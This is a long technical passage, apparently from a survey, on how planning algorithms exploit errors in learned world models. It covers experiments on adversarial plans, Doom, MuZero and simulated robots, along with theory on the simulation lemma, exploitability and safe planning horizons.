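4. The planner compares these estimates with the sums in the plan. The average squared difference is the plan's mismatch, r.
5. The planner adds a penalty for the mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ and ranks the candidates by the total:

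total cost = ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r

σ is the standard deviation across the candidates of the current iteration. Dividing one by the other puts the two quantities on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts.

In a made-up example, the predicted cost is 0.1 for an adversarial plan and 0.4 for a genuine one, so the planner would normally choose the adversarial plan. In each block, the adversarial plan's actions add up to 10, but its predicted states look like the result of actions adding up to 6, so its mismatch is (10 − 6)² = 16. The genuine plan's actions add up to 6 and the network estimates 5.5 from its predicted states, for a mismatch of 0.25. If the penalty is 0.05 times the mismatch, the total costs are 0.9 and about 0.41, and the planner chooses the genuine plan. It could still choose an adversarial plan whose actions agree with its predicted states.

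The network estimates only the sum of the five actions because two states five actions apart don't determine the individual ones. An agent that steps left and then right ends up in the same place as one that steps right and then left. On TwoRoom the network predicted the sums accurately, with an R² of 0.96, but a network trained to predict individual actions did no better than guessing their average. Penalising differences in individual actions, as the earlier method ACID does, therefore also penalises good plans.

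The table gives the share of problems solved by a single plan, without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM with clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| CEM stopped at its best iteration | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM with a check on individual actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The best-iteration figures overstate how well early stopping works, because they use the test problems to decide when to stop. On Wall, Tian and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five separately trained predictors. Penalising plans on which the predictors disagreed raised success to 61%. The round-trip check lengthened planning by only 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

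The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where the effects of actions within a block don't simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%. The check did not significantly improve any of the six planners with low rates, and success fell for five of them, most of all for JEPA-WM on Push-T, from 67% to 52%. The check is therefore suited to planners known to have high adversarial rates, and identifying them requires running their plans.

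Longer search also lowered success with the check on Wall, from 76% at 30 iterations to 65% at 60. The checking network is learned, so a longer search may find errors in it too.

### What replanning hides

Most published results for these world models come from agents that replan, which lets them recover from a bad plan. The standard test for Wall also stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans begin to get worse. Under those conditions, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. Replanning was less effective on Cube, where CEM reached 70% without the check and 81% with it.

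*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) examines failures on Cube in agents that do replan. For each failed run, it compares the predicted cost at the end of one search with the predicted cost at the start of the next, after the agent has acted and seen the result. In 23.3% of 150 runs with LeWM, the agent failed and the cost rose sharply between searches. With the paper's own model, SALT, this happened in 2.0%. A sharp rise would be expected after an adversarial plan, but some rise is likely even if the model is accurate, because the first cost comes from a finished search and the second from the first round of a new one.

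### Training inside a model of Doom

Researchers had seen optimizers exploit learned models well before these tests. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which an agent trained entirely inside a world model of a scene from the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute of play).

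The world model learned from games played at random. One network compressed each frame into a latent state, and a second predicted the next latent state and whether the agent would die. In a form of background planning, an evolutionary algorithm then trained a very small policy, with 1,088 parameters, inside this model by repeatedly trying 64 variants and shifting towards those that survived longest.

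In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it, "as if it has superpowers", according to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. The real game does not work this way. The policy also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

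To make such tricks harder, they adjusted the model's *temperature*, τ, which controls how randomly the network samples the next state from its predicted probability distribution. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested each policy in the real game.

| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
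| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The policies trained at the two lowest settings did worse in the real game than a random policy, which scores 210. At 1.15, the policy instead did better in the real game than in the noisier model, and it beat the best previously reported score of 820. With more noise than that, the model was too hard to learn in.

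The first row overstates the role of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.1, the model never produces a fireball, whatever the agent does. Any policy would score close to the maximum inside that model, so an agent can score high there without searching for errors. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because they depended on how the agent moved. The experiment varied the noise in the model but not the amount of optimization, so it doesn't show whether a longer search would have made the policies worse.

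### The ball that passes through the cup

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) used a better standard of comparison, the exact simulator. They ran the same planner with the simulator and with learned models on five simulated bodies. They trained the learned models on 500 recorded runs that ranged from random movement to expert behaviour. The planner, a form of CEM, replanned at every control step.

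For four of the five bodies, planning with a learned model earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. One of the four was a ball on a string that the agent has to swing into a cup. The planner often chose actions for which the model wrongly predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. The model had predicted collisions between the ball and the cup correctly along recorded action sequences, but the planner found a sequence for which the model's predictions were wrong.

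Planning failed completely for the fifth body, a humanoid figure. The planner found actions that, according to the model, made the figure float in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues compared the planner's predicted reward with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the exact simulator, but it often did with learned models, and for the humanoid it did so at almost every time step. It ran only one round of 200 to 500 samples at each control step, so even a short search can exploit the errors in a model that is bad enough.

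Ensembles helped but didn't solve the problem. Lutter and colleagues averaged the predicted reward over five networks, which doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task for one type of model and raised it by up to 20% on other tasks. The ball still went through the cup and the humanoid still floated. They also found that a model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well it worked for planning. Training the model to predict more steps ahead kept lowering its error, but beyond about ten steps the reward fell on two of the tasks. On the ball-and-cup task, the only models that earned a high reward used coarse time steps, and their error was ten times that of models with finer steps. For that task, the model has to keep the ball from passing through the cup, but what happens after the ball hits the cup matters little.

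### When more search helps or makes no difference

Several studies from 2026 found no harm from longer planning. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that widening the search raised success. In one Push-T test with a fixed total number of sampled plans, using them all in a single search at the start solved 70 of 144 problems, while spreading them over repeated replanning solved 52. After a wide search, picking one of the final candidates at random worked about as well as using the best-rated one. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) found that 8 and 30 iterations of CEM both solved 96% of problems on Push-T. These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, whose planners' success on Push-T fell little or not at all with longer planning.

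Some failures are not caused by the model. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned dynamics model with the real environment and left the cost function and the size of the search unchanged. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell. In the remaining failures, the planner had not found a plan that reached the goal, and a longer search might well have found one. On Wall, by contrast, correcting the model's labels more than doubled success with the same planner.

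*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) looked directly for exploitation and found little sign of it. Its planner, a form of model-predictive control, takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and improves each by following the gradient of the predicted return. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns stayed close.

The test covers only one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The planner also searches very little. It adjusts five candidates once over a 15-step horizon, which takes 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for a CEM planner in the same experiments. The candidates start from a policy trained for the task, so they are likely to stay near familiar behaviour. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning explain the result, and they caution that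 models of other environments may be less accurate. When they varied the planner's settings on Acrobot and two other tasks, using a different kind of world model, extra iterations or a longer horizon sometimes lowered the score, possibly because of errors in the model.

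## Can exploitation be avoided with an imperfect model?

Tests on a few tasks cannot establish that a model is safe to plan with, because a later search may find an error that earlier ones missed. Theorists instead assume a limit on the model's error and work out how badly a planner could perform. They have found that almost any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The resulting loss in performance has a limit, which depends on the size of the model's error and how far ahead the agent plans.

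### The simulation lemma

The basic result limits the error in a policy's predicted value. Kearns and Singh (2002) called it the *simulation lemma* in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, which studied how often an agent must try each action before it can rely on its learned model. In their version, if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to the real one, the predicted value of every policy is within a chosen tolerance of its real value. Doubling the number of states cuts the allowed model error to a quarter.

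The form in common use today does not depend on the number of states. For each state and action, it compares the model's probabilities for the next state with the real ones. The *total variation error* is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states. If a step right really succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the error is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly. Then for every policy π and state s,

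|V_π(s) − V̂_π(s)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

If h is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the right side equals δ·h(h−1), so it grows roughly with the square of the horizon. The model can go wrong at about h steps, and each mistake can affect the reward at about h later steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is much too high for long horizons. It allows the model to misplace another δ of the probability at every step without limit, so with δ = 0.01 the misplaced share would reach 200% after 200 steps. They instead followed the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. This is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps and never falls below zero. The resulting bound, B, is

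|V_π(s) − V̂_π(s)| ≤ B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

The table compares the two for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon h | Highest possible value | Usual bound | Tight bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No bound smaller than B can follow from δ alone, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches B exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. At a horizon of 100, the real value is 100 and the predicted value is 50.3.

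Lobel and Parr also considered a planner that finds the best policy in the model and follows it in reality. It loses at most 2B compared with the truly best policy. The bound by Arumugam and colleagues has the same factor of two. At a horizon of 10 with δ = 0.01, the planner loses at most 1.65 out of a possible 10.

### Exploitability as a reversed ranking

A model with large errors can still lead to the right choice if it misjudges all policies equally, while a model with errors of only 0.1 can reverse two policies that are close in value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by how models rank policies. Two dynamics models T and T′ are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

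J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

J is a policy's expected total discounted reward under the model in the subscript. If T is the real environment and T′ is a learned model, π is the better policy in reality, but the learned model gives π′ the higher value.

The paper's main theorem is that such a pair nearly always exists. Any two models are exploitable on every set of policies that contains an open subset, unless one model is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A model is trivial if all policies in the set have the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. A model that is value equivalent for every policy falls under the second exception.

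The corridor robot's policy consists of its probabilities of stepping right on squares 1, 2 and 3, so each policy is a point in a cube. A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some region of the cube, however small, in which all three probabilities can vary freely. The eight deterministic policies are the corners of the cube, so the set of them contains no open subset.

The theorem holds because of the *gradients* of the two value functions, the directions in which each value rises fastest as the policy changes. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, x and y. Near the current policy, the real value rises at a rate of 3 with x and 1 with y, while the predicted value rises at rates of 3 and 2. Lowering x by 0.01 and raising y by 0.02 then changes the real value by −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01 and the predicted value by −0.03 + 0.04 = +0.01, so the old and new policies form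 a reversed pair. A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

The proof must still rule out the case where the gradients point the same way throughout the region. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and if the gradients of two such functions point the same way throughout one small region, they do so everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies identically and so be equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

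Limiting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

But the theorem does not establish how much the reversed policies differ in value. If the predicted rates in the example were 3 and 1.01, almost identical to the real ones, a reversed pair would still exist. For the same reduction in x, y would have to rise by between 0.0297 and 0.03. At the midpoint of that range, the real and predicted values would each change by only about 0.00015.

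### The parallel with reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had proved the same theorem for errors in the reward function. In that setting, the dynamics are fixed and the agent optimizes a *proxy*, a reward function that imperfectly represents the true one. The proxy and the true reward function are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

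In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth 2. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse choice above a better one among the eight possible choices of rooms. But if the robot can act at random, this second proxy ranks cleaning the attic half the time, worth 0.5, above always cleaning the kitchen, worth 1.

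The proof by Skalse and colleagues relies on a policy's value being linear in the rewards. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because these multiply from one step to the next. The proof for dynamics models therefore needed the argument about ratios of polynomials, which also yields the earlier theorem as a special case. Any exploitable pair of dynamics models can be turned into a hackable pair of reward functions, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on the action, an error in the dynamics can't change the ranking of a policy that always takes the same action.

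Skalse and colleagues showed that, for finite sets of policies, there is always an imperfect reward proxy that never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing technical condition to that result, but finds no such guarantee for dynamics models and concludes that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". Its counterexample gives little cause for alarm, because it is a task with two states and three policies in which every possible dynamics model ranks the policies in the same order. The guarantee fails there only because it requires two models that rank the policies differently without reversing any pair.

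The simulation lemma gives a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. A model cannot reverse the ranking of two policies if their real values differ by more than twice its largest error in predicted value. From square 1 of the corridor, with γ at 0.9, each of the eight deterministic policies has a value of 8.1, 2 or 0, so a model that predicts all eight values with an error of less than 1 reverses no pair.

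### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, the paper also defines a tolerance. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and the difference in value exceeds ε under both models. If this happens, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. By the simulation lemma, each error is at most B, so it can only happen if B is greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

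H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly.

With ε = 1, the tolerance equals the highest reward for a single step. If δ is 0.01, then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which allows a discount factor γ of up to about 0.909. If δ is 0.0001, then H = (2 + √40,000)/2 = 101, which allows a γ of up to about 0.990. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

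This relation between horizon and accuracy assumes that the tolerated difference stays the same at every horizon. A difference of 1 is 9% of the highest possible value at a horizon of 11, but 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates a difference of 10% of the highest possible value, the condition becomes h ≤ 1 + 1/(9δ), and the allowed horizon grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

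| Largest error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula for H can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and has two actions. The first is safe, and the second has a 1% chance of sending the agent to a state that gives no reward forever. The model swaps these two actions, so the planner always picks the risky one. At a horizon of 11, it earns 10 instead of 11. At a horizon of 101, the same error loses it 50.5, half of the possible reward.

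### Less data, shorter horizon

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that an agent with a poor model can do better by planning less far ahead. They distinguished the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and determines the true value of the agent's behaviour, from the discount factor the agent uses for planning, which may be lower.

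They explain the benefit as protection against what Arumugam and colleagues later called planner overfitting. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is optimal under any dynamics, provided that no two actions tie. As γ rises, so does the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of dynamics. With ten states and two actions, this number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A planner with a higher γ thus chooses from a larger set of policies.

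For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five states with random probabilities. The agent's data consisted of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. With five runs, it observed each action in each state 2.5 times on average. They estimated a model from the data, computed the best policy in that model for discount factors between 0 and 0.99, and measured each policy's real value with the evaluation discount factor of 0.99. They repeated this with 1,000 data sets of each size for every environment.

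The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it remained well below 0.99 even with 50 runs. A related test shows the link to exploitation more directly. It gave the planner an equal number of observations of every action. As the planning discount factor rose, the policy's value in the learned model kept rising, while its real value rose and then fell. The planner computed exact optima, so weak search cannot explain the decline.

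The paper also proves a bound on the loss from planning with a shorter horizon. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the planning horizon but shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is too loose to use for choosing one. With 20 observations of each action in each state and a planning discount factor of 0.5, the bound exceeds 100 at 95% confidence, while the largest possible loss in these environments is 100.

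Random environments may also favour short horizons. Each action can lead to half of all the states, so the effects of a choice probably fade quickly and the agent loses little by ignoring them. In the corridor, however, any planning discount factor below 0.447 makes the robot take the reward of 2 instead of going for the reward of 10, even if its model is perfect.

A second experiment used UCT, a standard form of MCTS, with an accurate model of RockSample, a task in which a robot collects rocks on a map. The only source of error was the limited number of simulations. The agent earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. A deep search with too few simulations to estimate values well can therefore mislead an agent even when its model is accurate.

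### From a reversed pair to a bad choice

If a model ranks two policies in the wrong order but the planner rejects both, the result doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and call their definition arguably too strict. They note that it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

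In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a definition closer to what a designer cares about. A proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition for its guarantees. For a dynamics model, a natural counterpart would be whether planning with the model does worse in reality than the behaviour policy that produced the data. The simulation lemma rules this out if the best policy beats the behaviour policy by more than 2B.

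The relaxed definition misses some bad choices because the difference in value must exceed ε in the model as well as in reality. Suppose the first action is safe in reality and the second carries a 2% risk at each step, but the model gives both a risk of about 1%. At a horizon of 11, the model predicts a value of about 10 for both, while their real values are 11 and 9.17. If the second action comes out slightly ahead in the model, the planner chooses it and loses 1.83, yet the pair isn't 1-exploitable because the difference in the model is tiny. The 2B bound covers such cases within the safe horizon, where B is at most ε, so the planner loses at most 2ε if it finds the policy with the highest predicted value.

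### An error that nobody can measure

To use the safe horizon, a designer needs to know δ, the largest error over every state and action. Even for one action with two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires about 18,000 observations to establish with 95% confidence that an estimated probability is within 0.01 of the true one. An agent that sees camera images never visits most states.

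When the environment and the model are both deterministic, the model either predicts the right next state or puts all the probability on a wrong one, so a single mistake anywhere makes δ equal to 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then only 2. The corridor model that skips square 2 has δ = 1, even though it predicts the value of the policy "always step right" exactly.

A large δ therefore doesn't mean that exploitation will be severe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives several examples with three states and γ = 0.9, comparing policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. One learned model has δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another has δ = 0.64 and a largest reversal of 4.35. For both, the theorem guarantees only that no reversal exceeds about 8.5 to 8.8. A third model has δ = 0.14 and reverses no pair of policies.

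Part of the reason is that an error only matters where the policy encounters it. Lecture slides by Jamieson for a University of Washington course state the simulation lemma as an equation:

Q_π − Q̂_π = γ (I − γP̂_π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V_π

Q_π is the real value of taking an action and then following policy π, P contains the real transition probabilities, and a hat marks the model's version of each. For each state and action, (P − P̂)V_π is the difference in real value between where the action leads and where the model predicts it will lead. The inverse matrix weights these differences by how often the policy visits each state in the model, so errors at states it never reaches there do not affect the policy's rating.

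For a fixed policy, the real error can therefore be far below the worst case. This protects a planner less, because its choice of policy also determines which errors matter. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the single worst case with local estimates. Its method learns how much model error accumulates around each state and sets the planning horizon there accordingly.

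The theorems on exploitability also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm with continuous torques, and that the model and the environment have the same states. MuZero's latent states need not correspond to states of the game, so δ is not defined for its dynamics function. The value its model assigns to a policy can still be compared with the policy's real value.

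## How accurate is MuZero's model where its search goes?

He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents and compared the rewards their models predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The models were accurate for the actions an agent usually takes and less accurate for others. The policy prior keeps MuZero's search mostly to the usual actions. Without the prior, search with the learned model failed completely in two of three tasks.

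### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar actions

Thirty of the agents learned Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, and thirty learned Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely. The other twenty learned the Atari game Breakout. In the versions used, an action in a given state always has the same effect, so every sequence of actions has one correct total reward. He and colleagues took states from the agents' own play, ran action sequences through both the real environment and the model, and calculated the error over h steps:

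error = | Σₖ γᵏ · (rₖ − r̂ₖ) |, for k = 0, …, h − 1

Here rₖ is the real reward at step k and r̂ₖ is the predicted reward. The sum doesn't use the value network, so the error comes only from the world model.

The first test used each agent's own behaviour policy. Predictions a few steps ahead were almost exact, but the error grew with the horizon. The longest horizon was ten steps, or five in Breakout, which is as far as the models were unrolled in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour policy, the only policy covered by Grimm and colleagues' result for MuZero's loss.

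In the second test, He and colleagues ranked every possible action sequence of a fixed length by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose it. The sequences were eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, which gives 256 sequences per state in each task. The model's error was larger on less likely sequences in all three tasks and throughout training. The pattern became clearer late in training, possibly because the agents had become more predictable by then and collected less data on other sequences.

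No sensible agent would choose many of these sequences, so errors on them may not matter. The third test therefore used earlier and later versions of the same agent. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. This is a problem for planning, because search should find improvements like these later policies. If a model doesn't predict that a better policy is better, searching longer won't help. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

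These tests measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show how many of the errors a planner could exploit.

### Search without the policy prior

He and colleagues then tested the search without guidance from the prior. They gave every action the same prior probability and ran the search in both the learned model and the real environment. For comparison, they also ran it with MuZero's usual prior. To isolate the dynamics model's effect, they replaced the value network's estimates in all of these searches with random play-outs of up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

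| Task | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than in the real environment | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Does not beat the policy network alone |

The failure in Breakout is weak evidence against the model, because removing the prior hurt the search no more with the learned model than with the real dynamics. In the other two tasks, removing it hurt the search more with the learned model. More simulations quickly narrowed the gap between searches with and without the prior when the search used the real dynamics, but not when it used the learned model.

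The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that search can recover from a poor prior by exploring alternatives. This assumes that the search can identify good alternatives. In Lunar Lander, the search without a prior could explore all of them, but the learned model was too inaccurate for the search to identify the good ones.

The random play-outs make this a harsh test. They consist largely of actions a trained agent would rarely take, and in Lunar Lander they run for up to 128 steps in a model that was unrolled for ten steps during training. But the play-outs can't explain the whole failure, because the search with the normal prior used them too and still improved on the policy network in Lunar Lander.

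He and colleagues also compared the paths that the two kinds of search followed inside the model after 2,000 training steps in Cart Pole. With equal priors, the search spread its visits more widely, and the model's errors along its paths were larger. The larger errors alone don't prove that the search favored overrated states, because a search that picked unfamiliar actions at random would also run into them.

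### How the prior holds the search back

MuZero's policy network and dynamics function learn from the same games. If an action is rare in those games, the policy network gives it a low prior, and the dynamics function has little data from which to learn its effects. The search therefore tends to avoid actions whose results the model predicts badly, although MuZero does not measure how reliable its predictions are.

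Illegal moves are an extreme case because they never occur in MuZero's training games. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero doesn't need a list of legal moves below the root because the network quickly learns not to predict illegal ones.

How much the prior restrains the search also changes during training. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), a paper on planning under time pressure, describes how a network develops a tighter prior by learning to imitate its own searches, which makes later searches better targeted. With a learned model, a tighter prior also keeps the search closer to familiar behaviour.

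Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out how strong the restraint is. They showed that the selection rule divides its visits approximately as if it were solving this problem:

choose y to maximise Σₐ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

Here y is a way of dividing the visits among the |A| available actions, Q(a) is the value the search has found for action a, P is the prior and N is the number of simulations. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the visits match the prior exactly and grows as they move away from it. The first term rewards visits to actions with high values, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The best division gives action a the share

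λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the prior matters less as the search gets longer. Suppose there are two actions. The familiar one has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, which is correct. The other has a prior of 0.01 and is worth nothing, but the model rates it at 0.6. With c fixed at 1.25, the formula gives these shares:

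| Simulations N | Weight λ | Share of visits to the overrated action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 2% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 88% |

The model's error is the same in every row, but it affects only the longer searches. The formula also assumes that the search already has a value for both actions. In MuZero, an untried action starts with a value of 0, and the search in this example would first try the overrated action after about 1,800 simulations. A search of 800 simulations would end before it used the model's high estimate for that action.

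Grill and colleagues regard this slowness as a weakness. If a search finds a promising new state, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the discovery. They therefore let the agent act on the exact solution of the problem above, which reflects the discovery immediately, and this version outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks. A slow response is useful if the promising state is a prediction error, but it seems to have done more harm than good in those tasks.

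The prior also limits how much the search can improve the policy, because it keeps the search to familiar actions. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network far less than planning with the real dynamics did. MuZero can still improve a great deal over a full training run, because each small improvement changes the games it plays, which produces new data for its model. He et al. speculate that the learned model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, and much less by letting MuZero search for new behaviour.

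### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Longer searches should expose more of the model's errors, since the prior loses influence in them. In the MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go by comparing fully trained MuZero and AlphaZero agents at different thinking times. AlphaZero searches with the real rules. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. MuZero kept up with AlphaZero even at 10 seconds per move, or about 80,000 simulations at the same speed. Its model may still have mispredicted some positions in those searches, but the errors did not make it play worse than AlphaZero.

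Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go. The Atari agents had trained with 50 simulations per search. Their mean score over the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off, and it fell a little in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

Search may have less left to improve in Atari. With a single simulation, MuZero follows its policy network, and it already played well that way. The paper suggests that by the end of training the network has absorbed the benefits of search. This would explain why the scores levelled off, though not why they fell. The fall was small compared with the one Tian and colleagues measured on Wall, where the planner had no policy prior.

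### How much search adds after training

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much worse MuZero performs if it uses search throughout training but then acts directly from its policy network. They scaled scores so that a randomly initialised agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

| Task | Score without search after training |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman | 96.8 |
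| Cheetah (running) | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 32.6 |

Search mattered more during training than afterward, when only Go and Acrobot depended heavily on it. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Deeper search raised this to 68.5 when used only to compute training targets, to 66.7 when used only to choose actions during training, and to 90.3 when used for both. Limiting the training search trees to two steps still gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

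In every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues also gave fully trained agents more simulations than they had trained with. With 625 simulations, at least twelve times the usual number, the median score fell by 4.7 points. They suggest that compounding model errors may have caused this. When they replaced the learned model with the real environment, longer searches raised the median score by only about 2 points. Model error may therefore explain the loss, but correcting the model would not have made long searches very useful in most of these tasks. In Ms. Pacman, the real environment more than doubled the score, though it also let the search use information that the player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

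The model's errors had a clearer effect when the agents faced unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on up to 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved the score very slightly up to 125 simulations, then lowered it sharply. When search used the real environment instead, the score began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. The dynamics were exact in that case, so the decline points to errors in the policy and value networks.

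A test with breadth-first search supports this. This search ignores the prior, tries all actions in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Any amount of it made the agents' performance collapse, even in the real environment, where the search relied on no learned part except the value network. In Sokoban, a search that tried each of the five actions once did much worse than the policy network alone. The prior therefore protects MuZero from errors in its value estimates as well as in its dynamics.

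These agents are several years old, and newer ones often train their models differently. He and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for agents with additional training losses, such as one that requires predicted latent states to match encoded observations. They expect such losses to help models generalise when data are scarce. Hamrick and colleagues tried adding a loss for reconstructing observations in five of their tasks. The model became slightly more accurate, but the role of search stayed much the same. Nobody appears to have published comparable tests of MuZero's newer successors.

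### Training without new data

An agent that keeps acting in its environment can correct some of its model's errors. If the model overrates an action, the agent may take it, and the worse-than-predicted result joins the training data. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the search so that the agent sometimes tries actions its policy network rates as unlikely. In *offline* training, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and can't test actions that are missing from them. Model errors outside the recordings should therefore do the most damage in offline training.

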